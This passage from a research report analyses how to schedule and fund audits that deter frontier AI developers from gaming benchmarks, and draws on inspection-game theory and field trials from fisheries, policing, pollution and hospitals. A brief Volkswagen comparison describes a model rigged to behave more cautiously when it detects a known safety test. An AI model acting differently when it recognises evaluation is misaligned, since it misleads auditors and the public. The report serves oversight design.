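Lin and colleagues treat undisclosed and unannounced audits as much the same thing, but their model varies only the number of tests and contains no dates. Their result therefore supports publishing how much auditing there will be, but not telling a developer when the auditors will come. An overseer can publish a 10% audit rate and still choose at random which quarters to audit.

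### What makes up the penalty

A $200 million penalty might consist of a $60 million fine, $10 million in forfeited gains and $130 million in lost sales and reputation. Customers can't react to a finding they don't know about, so if the audit report stays confidential, the penalty falls to $70 million and the deterrence threshold rises from 10% to 29%. If the law also caps the fine at $10 million, the penalty falls to $20 million and the overseer has to audit every quarter. Publishing serious findings may therefore deter more than raising the maximum fine.

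Lin and colleagues find that raising fines has diminishing effects when a company can choose how far to comply. In their simulations, most of the benefit came before the fine reached about twice the cost of a single test. A developer can also choose how much to game a benchmark, adding 2 points to a score instead of 10. The threshold formula treats gaming as all or nothing, so it may overstate how well a very large penalty deters small amounts of gaming.

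### Audits that miss gaming or wrongly find it

A penalty has no effect if auditors can't find the gaming. With *g* at 10, the deterrence threshold depends on detection and penalty as follows:

| Detection probability (*d*) | *F* = 40 | *F* = 200 | *F* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No rate is enough | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 6% | 1% |

A cheaper audit can therefore make deterrence more expensive. Suppose that an AAL-1 audit, the lightest level that Brundage and colleagues describe, costs $0.5 million and has a 5% chance of finding deliberate gaming, while an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million and has a 50% chance. (Nobody knows the real probabilities.) With a penalty of $200 million, the overseer would have to carry out the AAL-1 audit every quarter, at $500,000 a quarter, but the AAL-2 audit in only one quarter out of ten, at an average of $100,000 a quarter. The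 cost of deterrence depends on the cost of an audit divided by its chance of finding gaming. The same ratio determines how much gaming there is in the inspection game without commitment.

Auditors may also accuse an honest developer. A better harness, for example, can make a score jump and leave traces that look like test preparation. If auditors wrongly find gaming in 10% of their audits of honest developers, honest developers risk the penalty too. Deterrence then depends on the difference between this rate and the 50% rate at which audits catch real gaming, so the threshold becomes 10/((0.5 − 0.1) × 200) = 12.5%.

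At that rate, wrongful findings cost an honest developer an average of 0.125 × 0.1 × $200 million = $2.5 million a quarter. Multiplying the penalty by ten and auditing a tenth as often leaves this average unchanged, but an honest developer would then, on rare occasions, face a $2 billion penalty. Courts would be unlikely to accept that, and it might make auditors reluctant to report anything uncertain. Very large penalties therefore require very reliable findings, which makes each audit more expensive.

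In Agarwal and colleagues' version of the game, wrongful findings also weaken the overseer's incentive to audit. If the overseer loses an average of 2 from lawsuits and lost credibility when it audits an honest developer, on top of the audit cost of 2, gaming rises from 10% to (2 + 2)/(20 + 2) = 18%. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections that can produce false alarms and assumes that the inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance. For AI audits, an overseer could publish what counts as gaming and how strong the evidence has to be, without revealing the date of an audit or the fresh tasks it will use.

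### Only a handful of developers

With hundreds of companies, a 10% quarterly audit rate produces a steady flow of audits, and companies can learn from what happens to others. With five developers, it produces one audit every two quarters on average, and each developer has a 66% chance of going a year without one. A developer might conclude from a quiet year or two that the announced rate isn't real, even if the lottery was fair.

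A small market also makes heavy penalties harder to impose. A government that uses a developer's models in its own departments may hesitate to ban them, and customers with few alternatives may stay despite a scandal. If developers expect this, *F* is smaller than the law suggests. But customers who do leave will probably go to a close rival, which could make the loss of reputation more damaging.

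The small number of developers also makes cost a weaker reason to keep audits rare. Auditing five developers every quarter at $1 million per audit would cost $20 million a year. A large government institute could afford that, so the shortage of specialists and the disruption to developers are stronger reasons. An overseer could compensate for a low penalty by auditing each developer every other quarter, at $10 million a year, if it could find the staff.

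### Paying the auditors

The analysis so far assumes that auditors do their best. But thorough work costs them more, and whoever pays them may struggle to tell whether they did it. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this problem in a proposed system of "regulatory markets". The government sets targets, and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check that the targets are met. In the paper's model, companies race to release a new capability, and neglecting safety makes them faster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company forces it to slow down.

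Each regulator either pays for good testing, which is expensive, or saves the money and detects nothing. Companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be. Good testing can deter companies from being unsafe if it is effective enough. Paying every regulator the same doesn't help, because the ones that save money on testing still earn more.

The alternative of paying the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches fails, because effective deterrence leaves no violations to find. Suppose the bounty is 3 and good testing costs 1. If companies respond to good testing by being safe, the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. It would do better not to invest in good testing, and then companies would neglect safety again. An overseer struggles to keep auditing honest developers for the same reason.

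Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the regulator unless the government learns that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With a payment of 3, a regulator that invests in good testing and deters companies earns 3 − 1 = 2. One that doesn't invest keeps 3 unless the government discovers its failure. Investing therefore earns the regulator more if the government discovers more than a third of such failures. This is demanding, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would still need a strong capacity of its own to monitor AI companies. They also warn that very generous payments can lead to overregulation where the risks are low.

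Their results come from a model with 50 companies and 50 regulators, in which successful strategies spread as others copy them. With five developers and a few qualified auditors, each would have far fewer others to copy, and losing one client could ruin an auditor. But neither the basic problem with bounties nor the advantage of paying for audits that find nothing depends on the size of the market.

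An overseer can also test its auditors. Agarwal and colleagues cite a theoretical result by David Rahman that occasional, deliberately arranged violations can keep a monitor honest. With a developer's cooperation, an overseer could plant signs of gaming in test logs and see whether the auditors notice. This would give auditors something to find even when every developer is honest, and it would let the overseer estimate the detection probability *d*. The estimate would be rough at first, since five finds in ten trials are consistent with values of *d* from about 0.2 to 0.8.

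## Theory and simulation: what changes when developers can anticipate the audit

The 10% deterrence threshold assumes that audits are chosen by a lottery the developer can't predict. Whether gaming is worthwhile in a given quarter depends on how likely an audit is, given everything the developer knows at that point. If the developer can see audits coming, the average audit rate is therefore a poor guide to its incentives. For example, an overseer that audits every tenth quarter, on dates published years ahead, also has an audit rate of 10%, but the developer runs no risk of an audit in the other nine quarters.

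### When no warning is good news

An advance signal is anything a developer can use to judge whether an audit is more or less likely now, such as a request for access or a recent visit. In the running example, gaming earns $10 million a quarter, discovery costs $200 million, and an audit finds gaming half the time. Suppose the overseer audits in 15% of quarters, well above the threshold, but a warning precedes 80% of its audits and also appears in 5% of quarters without one.

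Of 2,000 such quarters, 300 have an audit, and 60 of those audits come without a warning. The other 1,700 have no audit, and 1,615 of them pass without a false alarm. The developer therefore sees no warning in 1,675 quarters, and 60 of those (3.6%) have an audit. When the developer sees a warning, the chance of an audit is 74%.

A developer that games only when it sees no warning will do so in about 84% of quarters. In each of those quarters, it gains $10 million and loses an average of 0.036 × 0.5 × $200 million = $3.6 million. Auditors would catch it about once in 17 years. Most audits would fall in quarters when the developer was not gaming, so nine out of ten would find nothing.

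To restore deterrence, the overseer has to audit so often that even a quarter without a warning carries a 10% chance of an audit. If *θ* is the threshold, *w* the share of audits that a warning precedes, and *f* the share of audit-free quarters with a false alarm, the audit rate must be at least

*q* = *θ*(1 − *f*) / (*θ*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *w*)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.18), or about 34.5%. For five developers and audits at $1 million each, the yearly cost rises from $2 million to $6.9 million. The last few leaks are the most expensive:

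| Share of audits preceded by a warning | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 5% (the warning carries no information) | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 68% |

The overseer could also make its warnings less informative by sending some access requests that aren't followed by an audit. At an audit rate of 15%, it would have to send these false alarms in about 68% of audit-free quarters. The chance of an audit would then be 17% after a warning and 10% without one, which is enough to deter gaming in both cases. But the developer would be preparing for auditors in most quarters, and its staff would soon resent the extra work.

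Even without a contact in the overseer's office, a developer can predict an audit from the pattern of past visits, as fish sellers did in a Chilean trial of inspection schedules. A signal that an audit is coming is useful only if it leaves the developer enough time to act. If a developer has spent six months training a model on a benchmark's questions, three weeks' warning will help only if the developer can remove the traces in that time.

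### Letting auditors look back

If auditors can read records of earlier quarters, a developer has to worry about future audits as well as the current one. Gaming has no expected net gain if the chance that an audit ever finds it is at least *g*/*F*, which is 10/200 = 5% in the example.

At an audit rate of 5%, half the 10% minimum, gaming that is visible for only one quarter is caught with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, which is too low. If it stays visible for four quarters, auditors have four chances to find it, and the probability rises to 1 − (1 − 0.025)⁴, or about 9.6%. If auditors can look back four quarters, the minimum audit rate therefore falls to about 2.5%, or an average of one audit per developer every ten years. If they can look back eight quarters, it falls to 1.3%.

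Look-back also makes warnings less useful to the developer. In the earlier example with an audit rate of 15%, a developer that games in a quarter without a warning faces a 3.6% chance of an audit in that quarter, but a 15% chance in each of the next three. Warnings in those later quarters come too late to help, because the records already exist. Auditors would find the gaming about 22% of the time, more than four times the rate deterrence requires.

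An overseer with good enough records hardly needs surprise audits. If auditors come every March and examine the whole past year, they check each quarter once and detect any gaming in it half the time. Gaming in a quarter then loses the developer $100 million on average, for a gain of $10 million. This overseer audits in 25% of quarters, ten times as often as the lottery with a four-quarter look-back, but it can announce its audit dates in advance.

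These figures assume that audits are independent from quarter to quarter. If an overseer never returns within a year of a visit, a developer that has just been audited can game for several quarters, and a look-back of only a quarter or two might not reach them. The figures also assume that each audit is a fresh chance to notice the gaming, although a second team might miss it for the same reason as the first. This second assumption hardly matters at a 5% audit rate, because two audits in one year are rare. If half of all gaming were impossible to find, and auditors always found the rest, the probability would be 9.3% instead of 9.6%.

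How the penalty is charged matters more. A developer that games in every quarter might pay a single $200 million penalty no matter how many of those quarters the audit finds. An audit that covers four gamed quarters would find at least one of them 94% of the time, so the average loss is 0.05 × 0.94 × $200 million = $9.4 million a quarter. This is slightly less than the gain, so habitual gaming would be profitable even though gaming in a single quarter would not. The overseer can prevent this by charging for each gamed quarter it finds. Reputational damage would not multiply with the number of quarters, but if $70 million of the penalty consists of fines and forfeited gains that do, the average loss rises to about $13 million a quarter.

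Above all, the figures assume that the developer can't alter the records.

### Clean-up time and notice

A developer that has notice of an audit can remove any evidence that takes less time to clean up than the notice period. It could delete a log or replace a harness within hours. Removing memorised test questions from a model probably takes weeks, since the developer has to retrain it and check that nothing else broke. Staff who remember what happened are harder to deal with, and anyone pressured to stay silent may tell the auditors about the pressure.

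Suppose auditors find the gaming through logs in 30% of audits and through tests of the model in another 20%, which together give the 50% detection probability. With three weeks' notice, the developer can clean up the logs but can't retrain the model. Detection falls to 20%, and the audit rate needed to deter gaming rises from 10% to 10/(0.2 × 200) = 25%. With six months' notice, the developer can do both, so detection falls to zero and no audit rate is high enough to deter gaming.

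Three weeks' notice might therefore do no harm in an audit of training data that an outside party already holds, but ruin an audit of logs on the developer's own servers. An overseer that has to give notice could ask the developer to preserve its records once the notice arrives, but would have to trust it to comply. It is safer to copy the records to an outside party as the developer creates them.

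### Random visits and fixed dates

Economists disagree about when an inspector should be predictable, mainly because they assume the inspector has different aims and powers. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares a school test to police trying to deter speeding. Whether to announce what will be checked depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. For pupils who find learning hard, Lazear favours announcing exactly what the test will cover, because an incentive spread over the whole syllabus might be too weak to make them study.

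The same reasoning applies to an overseer that can afford an audit in only 5% of quarters and has no look-back. If it chooses among all quarters at random, the chance of an audit in each quarter is 5%, below the 10% threshold, and the developer always games. If it announces that it will audit only in the first and third quarters of each year, the chance in those quarters rises to 10% and gaming stops for half the year. An overseer that can afford a 10% audit rate should instead keep the dates secret, since it can deter gaming in every quarter.

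Police sometimes concentrate their effort in the same way. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) argue in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that intermittent heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. An understaffed AI institute might likewise announce that this year it will audit only tests of hacking ability. Developers could then game the biology tests with little fear of an audit, so this policy suits an overseer that has already failed to get an adequate budget.

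*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models an overseer that can afford to keep a firm working hard all the time and wants to do so cheaply. The firm earns more when the public believes its product is good. The product's quality changes partly by chance and partly through the firm's effort, and an inspection reveals that quality to everyone. There are no fines, so the firm works only to protect its reputation.

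If the overseer cares only about incentives, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random with a constant hazard rate, so that an inspection is equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was. Using a separate lottery each quarter to decide whether to inspect comes close to this. Fixed dates are more expensive because the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, and the overseer has to schedule inspections often enough to motivate the firm even then.

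For example, half of the effect of today's work might fade within a year, and the firm might work only if it expects at least half to survive until the next inspection. With fixed dates, the overseer has to inspect every year, and by the eleventh month the firm has far more incentive than it needs. If inspections come at random *m* times a year on average, the expected surviving share is *m*/(*m* + 0.69), so an average of 0.69 inspections a year is enough, almost a third fewer than with fixed dates.

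Fixed dates are better if the overseer wants the information for its own sake, perhaps to decide whether to approve a product. A random policy will sometimes schedule an inspection the day after the last one, when little can have changed. With fixed dates, the overseer can wait until there is enough uncertainty to justify the cost of a new inspection. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of random inspection, because a restaurant could clean up just for an announced visit. Their example of periodic review is aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

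An overseer with both aims should combine scheduled and random inspections. After an inspection, the firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When it ends, the overseer inspects some firms at once and puts the others in a pool from which it draws at random. This assumes that the overseer can commit to the policy and that the firm gains enough from a good reputation to make the effort worthwhile.

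### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Whether fixed or random audit dates work better can also depend on the kind of work. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, cite a result that fixed dates give the best incentives when an agent has to achieve a breakthrough, and random dates when it has to avoid a breakdown. This is because neglect lengthens the first kind of project and shortens the second.

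A neglected power plant, for instance, might have a 50% chance of breaking down each year, while a well-run one never does. If an inspector always comes after two years, only 25% of neglected plants are still running, so most careless managers never face the inspection. If the inspector instead comes after either one year or three, with equal probability, the inspection reaches (50% + 12.5%)/2, or about 31%, of neglected plants. A well-run plant still gets one inspection, so the cost is the same (ignoring the value of paying later), but careless managers face a greater threat of inspection.

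In a research project, a diligent team might have a 50% chance of success each year, while an idle one never succeeds. The idle team is certain to face an inspection whether the date is fixed at two years or set by the coin toss. With the fixed date, only 25% of diligent teams will still be working and need an inspection, compared with 31% with the coin toss, so the fixed date is cheaper.

The coin toss wouldn't work for long at the power plant. A manager who got through the first year without a visit would know that the inspector was coming in the third, and could relax until then. A constant chance of inspection avoids this because the manager learns nothing from the time that has passed.

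These examples assume that an inspection always detects neglect. If inspections can miss some, the overseer has a reason to wait after each one, because a second inspection a week later would find little new evidence. The best policy for preventing breakdowns may then be a period without inspections, followed by inspections at random times. If neglect makes a breakdown only slightly more likely, the benefit of spacing out inspections matters most, and fixed dates are best again.

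A developer that knows about the quiet spell could use it for gaming. The policy still works because evidence of neglect then remains for the next inspection to find. Look-back depends on the same condition, which fails if the developer can erase the evidence by working hard just before a visit, as a student does by cramming. Random dates are therefore better when clean-up is fast, whatever the type of project.

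### An overseer that can't bind itself

Achim and Knoepfle find a reason to inspect on fixed dates even when random ones would be cheaper. In their model, a company reports whether it is complying, and an overseer can inspect it and impose fines but can't commit to a policy. They mention Boeing, which was certifying nearly all its own work by 2018, as a warning about trusting such reports without enough oversight.

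In the best equilibrium, the overseer inspects at regular intervals while the company reports that it is complying. When the company admits a breach, it pays fines, and inspections stop until it complies again. It pays less if it discloses a breach early, so it has no reason to wait and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection. The company tells the truth and tries its best to comply, so the overseer already knows the results of the inspections it pays for.

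The overseer keeps paying for inspections on the scheduled dates because the company would notice if it skipped one. The company would then conclude that nobody was watching and stop making an effort, which would be worse for the overseer than paying for the inspection. If the dates were random and secret, the company couldn't tell whether the overseer had skipped an inspection or none was due, so the overseer would be tempted to skip inspections to save money.

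If the overseer could commit to an inspection policy, random inspections would cost less than inspections on fixed dates. The difference is especially large when compliance can change quickly. A company that expects to be compliant again by a known inspection date has little to fear from that inspection. The faster compliance can change, the more frequent fixed inspections have to be, and their cost rises without limit. With random inspections, the overseer can threaten an immediate visit without inspecting constantly.

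Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways of making random inspections credible. One is to separate the body that decides on an inspection from the one that pays for it. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits, and the Bundesbank carries them out. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results, so that anyone can check that inspections continue. The American body that oversees company auditors publishes roughly 100 to 300 inspection reports a year. With only five frontier developers, audits would be too rare for the second approach to work well, so separating the two roles seems more promising for AI.

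An overseer that values learning from monitoring can partly make up for being unable to commit to monitoring in advance. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an overseer that uses the violations it has already detected to learn where others are likely. The risk changes over time, and only monitoring produces new data. An overseer that considers only the immediate benefit stops monitoring wherever violations seem unlikely, and gains nothing from its data in the long run. One that also values what it might learn keeps monitoring longer, and offenders commit fewer violations because they know this.

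The benefit disappears if potential offenders can see the same detection data as the overseer, because they can then work out how suspicious it is and offend more often when it thinks the risk is low. In the model by Che and colleagues, halving the overseer's suspicion doubles the rate of violations, until everyone who can offend does. That model has a large population of offenders who each rarely get an opportunity, unlike the market for frontier AI. A developer also knows its own audit history, so it starts with some of the overseer's data. Still, an overseer that uses past findings to choose its next audit has good reason to keep its current suspicions private, even if it publishes the findings and the overall audit rate.

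### The case of a frontier developer

None of these models describes a frontier AI developer, so any choice between them is an inference. An overseer worried about gaming wants the developer to test honestly and keep its safeguards working, which is closer to maintaining a plant than to working towards a breakthrough, as a developer does when it builds a more capable AI model. The case for random audits is fairly strong if a falsely low danger score makes a serious accident more likely and the accident would end the product or bring in a much harsher regime.

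It is weaker for inflated capability scores, which might keep a weak product on the market longer, so that gaming would prolong the project instead of shortening it. But a developer can quickly clean up many of the traces, such as test logs, which again favours random dates. The main exception would be an overseer with complete records that the developer couldn't alter.

Overseers also want information for its own sake, particularly before a release, so they should probably review models on predictable occasions and add random audits to deter gaming between reviews. Release reviews alone would leave the developer free to game at other times, unless auditors could examine its earlier conduct far enough back.

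A new agency with an uncertain budget might do better to begin with fixed audit dates, because developers and the public would notice if it missed one. It could switch to random audits once its funding was secure and another body ran the lottery. The fixed schedule would be less efficient for those few years, but it would deter more than a random policy that nobody believes in.

### A simulation with hidden and published dates

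Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure to a regulator in each of 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports, like those the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. The true figure starts at 50% and drifts randomly, and a dishonest company adds 5 percentage points when reporting it. The auditor checks some of the reports and flags any that differ from the truth by more than sampling error would explain. Burnat and Davidson ran each combination of company and auditor 30 times with different random numbers.

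In one version, the auditor picked four of the 12 rounds at random but told the company which ones. The company reported honestly in those rounds and added 5 points in the other eight. The auditor did not detect this in any run, so choosing the dates at random was useless once the company knew them. A policy of auditing two known rounds, and every later round after a suspicious result, also failed because the company was honest in both known rounds and nothing looked suspicious.

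When the auditor kept the four dates private, it detected the misreporting in every run. A company that added 5 points in every round lasted 1.3 rounds on average. One that guessed four dates and reported honestly on those dates lasted 2.1 rounds.

The contrast is clear, but most of it follows from simple arithmetic. The guessing company could escape only by picking exactly the right four rounds out of 12, and there are 495 possible combinations. The auditor also checked a third of all rounds, much more often than the rare audits considered here. If it had held a 10% lottery in each round, 28% of the 12-round runs would have contained no audit. The figure of 1.3 rounds therefore can't be applied to an overseer that audits once every few years.

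The simulation includes no gains or penalties for the company, so it models detection but not deterrence. The simulated company follows its instructions to the end, whatever happens to it. A real company might stop misreporting after being caught, or never start. It might also continue if it gained more from a round of misreporting than it lost by being discovered, however quickly the auditor found it.

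Burnat and Davidson also describe a kind of misreporting that no audit schedule can catch. The auditor allows for sampling error, and the allowance grows as the sample shrinks. For a figure near 50%, the allowance is about 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company that bases its report on 100 cases can add 5 points to its figure and stay within the allowance, even if the auditor checks every round. The detection probability for this kind of misreporting is zero, so the deterrence threshold is infinite.

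A developer could do something similar by reporting a danger score from 100 tasks when it could have run 1,000. In the simulation, the remedy was to flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases, and the auditor then caught the small-sample company at its first audit. But this rule would also flag an honest company that had only 300 cases, and some tests of dangerous abilities are hard to expand to 500. In those cases, an auditor could add its own new tasks instead of giving a small sample the benefit of the doubt.

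## Field evidence from other inspected industries

Nobody appears to have run a field trial of audit timing on AI developers. The best available evidence comes from markets, roads, factories and hospitals, where researchers have randomly varied inspections or compared behaviour with and without an inspector present.

### A fish ban in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, while the fish reproduce, but many market vendors sell it anyway. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial of inspections during the 2015 ban. The trial covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between open-air markets on fixed days of the week. The national fisheries service inspected them on schedules the researchers drew up.

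The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. Inspectors on a predictable schedule came at the same time on the same day each week. For unpredictable schedules, the researchers picked the day at random but kept the number of weekly visits the same. They separately varied the frequency, planning one visit a week for some circuits and two for others. Vendors caught by inspectors lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

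Inspectors' records would miss whatever vendors hid, so the researchers also sent 29 mystery shoppers, trained to pass for ordinary customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when none was on display. The table shows the change in the share of stalls selling hake in any form, compared with control markets.

| Schedule | Circuits | Average visits in the month | Change in stalls selling hake | Cost per fish saved |
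|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | 2.4 | −6 points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable | 44 | 2.7 | −19 points | $4.51 |
| High frequency | 34 | 4.1 | −7 points | $17.79 |
| Low frequency | 49 | 1.4 | −16 points | $4.13 |

Each circuit is counted in two comparisons, one of predictability and one of frequency. Unpredictable visits reduced sales about three times as much as predictable ones. If the two schedules worked equally well, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. Unpredictable visits cost the fisheries service 10% more because it had to keep staff on call, but the cost per fish saved was about a third as high.

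The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for unpredictable visits runs from a fall of about 1 point to a fall of 38 points. Inspected markets also started the month with 9 or 10 points more hake on sale than control markets. That gap may have arisen by chance, in which case some of the later fall would have happened without the visits.

The inspectors made fewer visits than planned, and 31% of the circuits assigned to inspection were never visited. Low-frequency circuits averaged 1.4 visits in the month. A vendor who has seen one inspection can't tell a fixed schedule from a random one, so most of the benefit of unpredictability presumably came from the circuits visited more often.

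### What the vendors learned

Vendors found two ways to keep selling hake. Some kept it in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were lenient about it. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" fish. Many vendors told the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

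These tricks spread during the month. By the last week, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or icing it, and after a fourth inspection almost all of them were. The shoppers saw neither trick in control markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one. An earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018), reports that hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. Only about 3% of vendors in inspected circuits hid hake, so that ratio comes from few cases. It is plausible, though, because vendors who got frequent, predictable visits had the best chance to learn when the inspectors came and where they looked.

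Open display of hake was easy for inspectors to check, but an agency that relied on it alone would have overestimated how well its inspections worked. In circuits that had inspections but no publicity campaign, the share of stalls openly displaying hake fell by 18 percentage points. The share selling it in any form fell by 13 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

The inspectors found illegal hake in 11% of their stall checks, about a third of the rate the shoppers observed. Some of the gap may come from vendors who left their hake at home when they expected a visit. But suppose an inspector has a one-in-three chance of finding hake at a stall that sells it, and the fine is $200. A vendor who works four days a week and gets one random visit then faces an average fine of about $17 for each day he sells hake (¼ × ⅓ × $200). If the inspectors always come on Wednesday, the average fine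 for selling hake is $67 on Wednesday and nothing on the other three days.

Some vendors seem to have moved their sales to days when they were less likely to be inspected. In the second half of the month, the same vendors tended to sell more hake on weekdays when inspectors had not visited them than on weekdays when inspectors had. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the fisheries service chose which markets within a circuit to visit.

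### Surprise on the road and in the air

In a second randomised trial, unpredictable checks again worked better. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with police in Rajasthan, India, on checkpoints for drunk drivers. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, where drivers who knew about it could take another road, and others rotated it among three locations. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect.

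Air pollution can rise between inspections when the dates are predictable. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which also cover the days in between, and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days. The gap averaged only about 1.6%, but it was larger when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Ordinary weekly traffic patterns can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle puts monitored days equally often on every day of the week.

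Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests to Zou that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The areas with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of mining and wood product manufacturing, according to the American Economic Association's summary. The study shows that people exploit a known schedule, but not how much a secret one would help, because Zou had no group of cities with random monitoring dates.

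Some local governments may also have switched their monitors off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to shut down when the local government had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters that fit this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. If a developer keeps its own test logs, an auditor should likewise check whether gaps in the logs coincide with the periods the developer would most like to hide.

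### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Secret dates don't help if the product can detect a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that did this. Laboratories tested emissions by running a car on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure, then turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

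Regulators could have tested the cars in the laboratory on random days for years and seen nothing wrong. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment in the cars and measured emissions on ordinary roads, where the software couldn't detect that the cars were being tested.

Volkswagen also risked a large penalty. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of compensating customers. The affected American models went back to 2009. The people responsible presumably either didn't think about the penalty or expected never to pay it.

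An AI developer could do something similar by making a model behave more cautiously when a request looks like a known safety test. Auditors could look for this by putting the same dangerous request into unfamiliar, realistic settings. They could also inspect the training records, just as someone could have found Volkswagen's cheating by reading its software, without a road test.

### Do more inspections help?

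In Chile, the circuits with frequent visits did worse than those with few, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that an overseer may do better by inspecting less often. They argue that each visit discourages selling by making another visit seem more likely, but also makes selling safer by showing vendors how inspectors search. The two groups' weekly results began alike and then diverged, as this account predicts.

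The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The difference between frequent and infrequent visits could easily be due to chance, since a gap this large would arise 28% of the time if frequency had no effect. In the paper's simulations, frequent visits also become more effective again once vendors have learned all the tricks. A one-month trial is more likely to cover the period when learning helps vendors most, whereas AI developers and their overseers will deal with each other for years.

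In *Monitoring Corruption*, a 2007 paper about road building in Indonesia, Benjamin Olken found a clear benefit from more audits. About 600 villages had received government money for a road. Before construction began, officials told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The usual chance was about 4%. After the roads were finished, engineers dug into them to estimate how much material the builders had used. Olken's team then compared the estimated cost with the village's reported spending.

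About 28% of reported spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. This was a large fall, but much of the theft continued despite a 25-fold increase in the probability of an audit. Government auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, which seldom led to prosecution, so punishment remained far from certain even when an audit was guaranteed. Officials also gave more of the jobs on audited projects to their relatives, which suggests that some corruption shifted to forms that auditors were less likely to object to.

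The Indonesian audits worked even though the villages knew about them before construction began. But a village can't replace the gravel missing from a finished road just before the auditors arrive.

Increasing inspections had a much smaller effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator and a sample of 960 factories. They doubled the inspection rate for half of the factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

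One reason is that the regulator kept its severe penalties mostly for extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of those than the visits it chose itself. In a model fitted to the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number assigned at random. When the regulator chose, half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

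Auditing by lottery would be wasteful if an overseer had good reason to suspect one developer, because every developer would have the same chance of an audit. But while smoke gives some indication of how much a factory pollutes, a low danger score may come from a safe model or a weak test. An overseer could reserve part of its budget for suspicious-looking cases and use the rest for a lottery.

### After the inspector leaves

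Hospitals provide the clearest comparison of behaviour during and outside an inspection. The Joint Commission, an American accreditation body, inspects them without notice. AcademyHealth explains that its visits come every 18 to 36 months and last a week, and losing accreditation can damage a hospital's reputation or even close it. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in other weeks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*, the study used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 and covered the three weeks before and after each visit.

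Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during a hospital inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. That is about one fewer death per 550 patients. At major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The adjusted difference there was 0.38 percentage points, but its confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.74, almost reaches zero. The number of admissions and the length of stay didn't change significantly, so hospitals probably didn't just turn patients away that week.

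The improvement doesn't seem to come from the things that inspectors check, such as infections caught in hospital. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggest staff were more vigilant in general. If so, watching some of the work improved the rest too, which is the opposite of what the two-task model predicts when tasks compete. But the study found no significant change in its secondary outcomes, so nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently.

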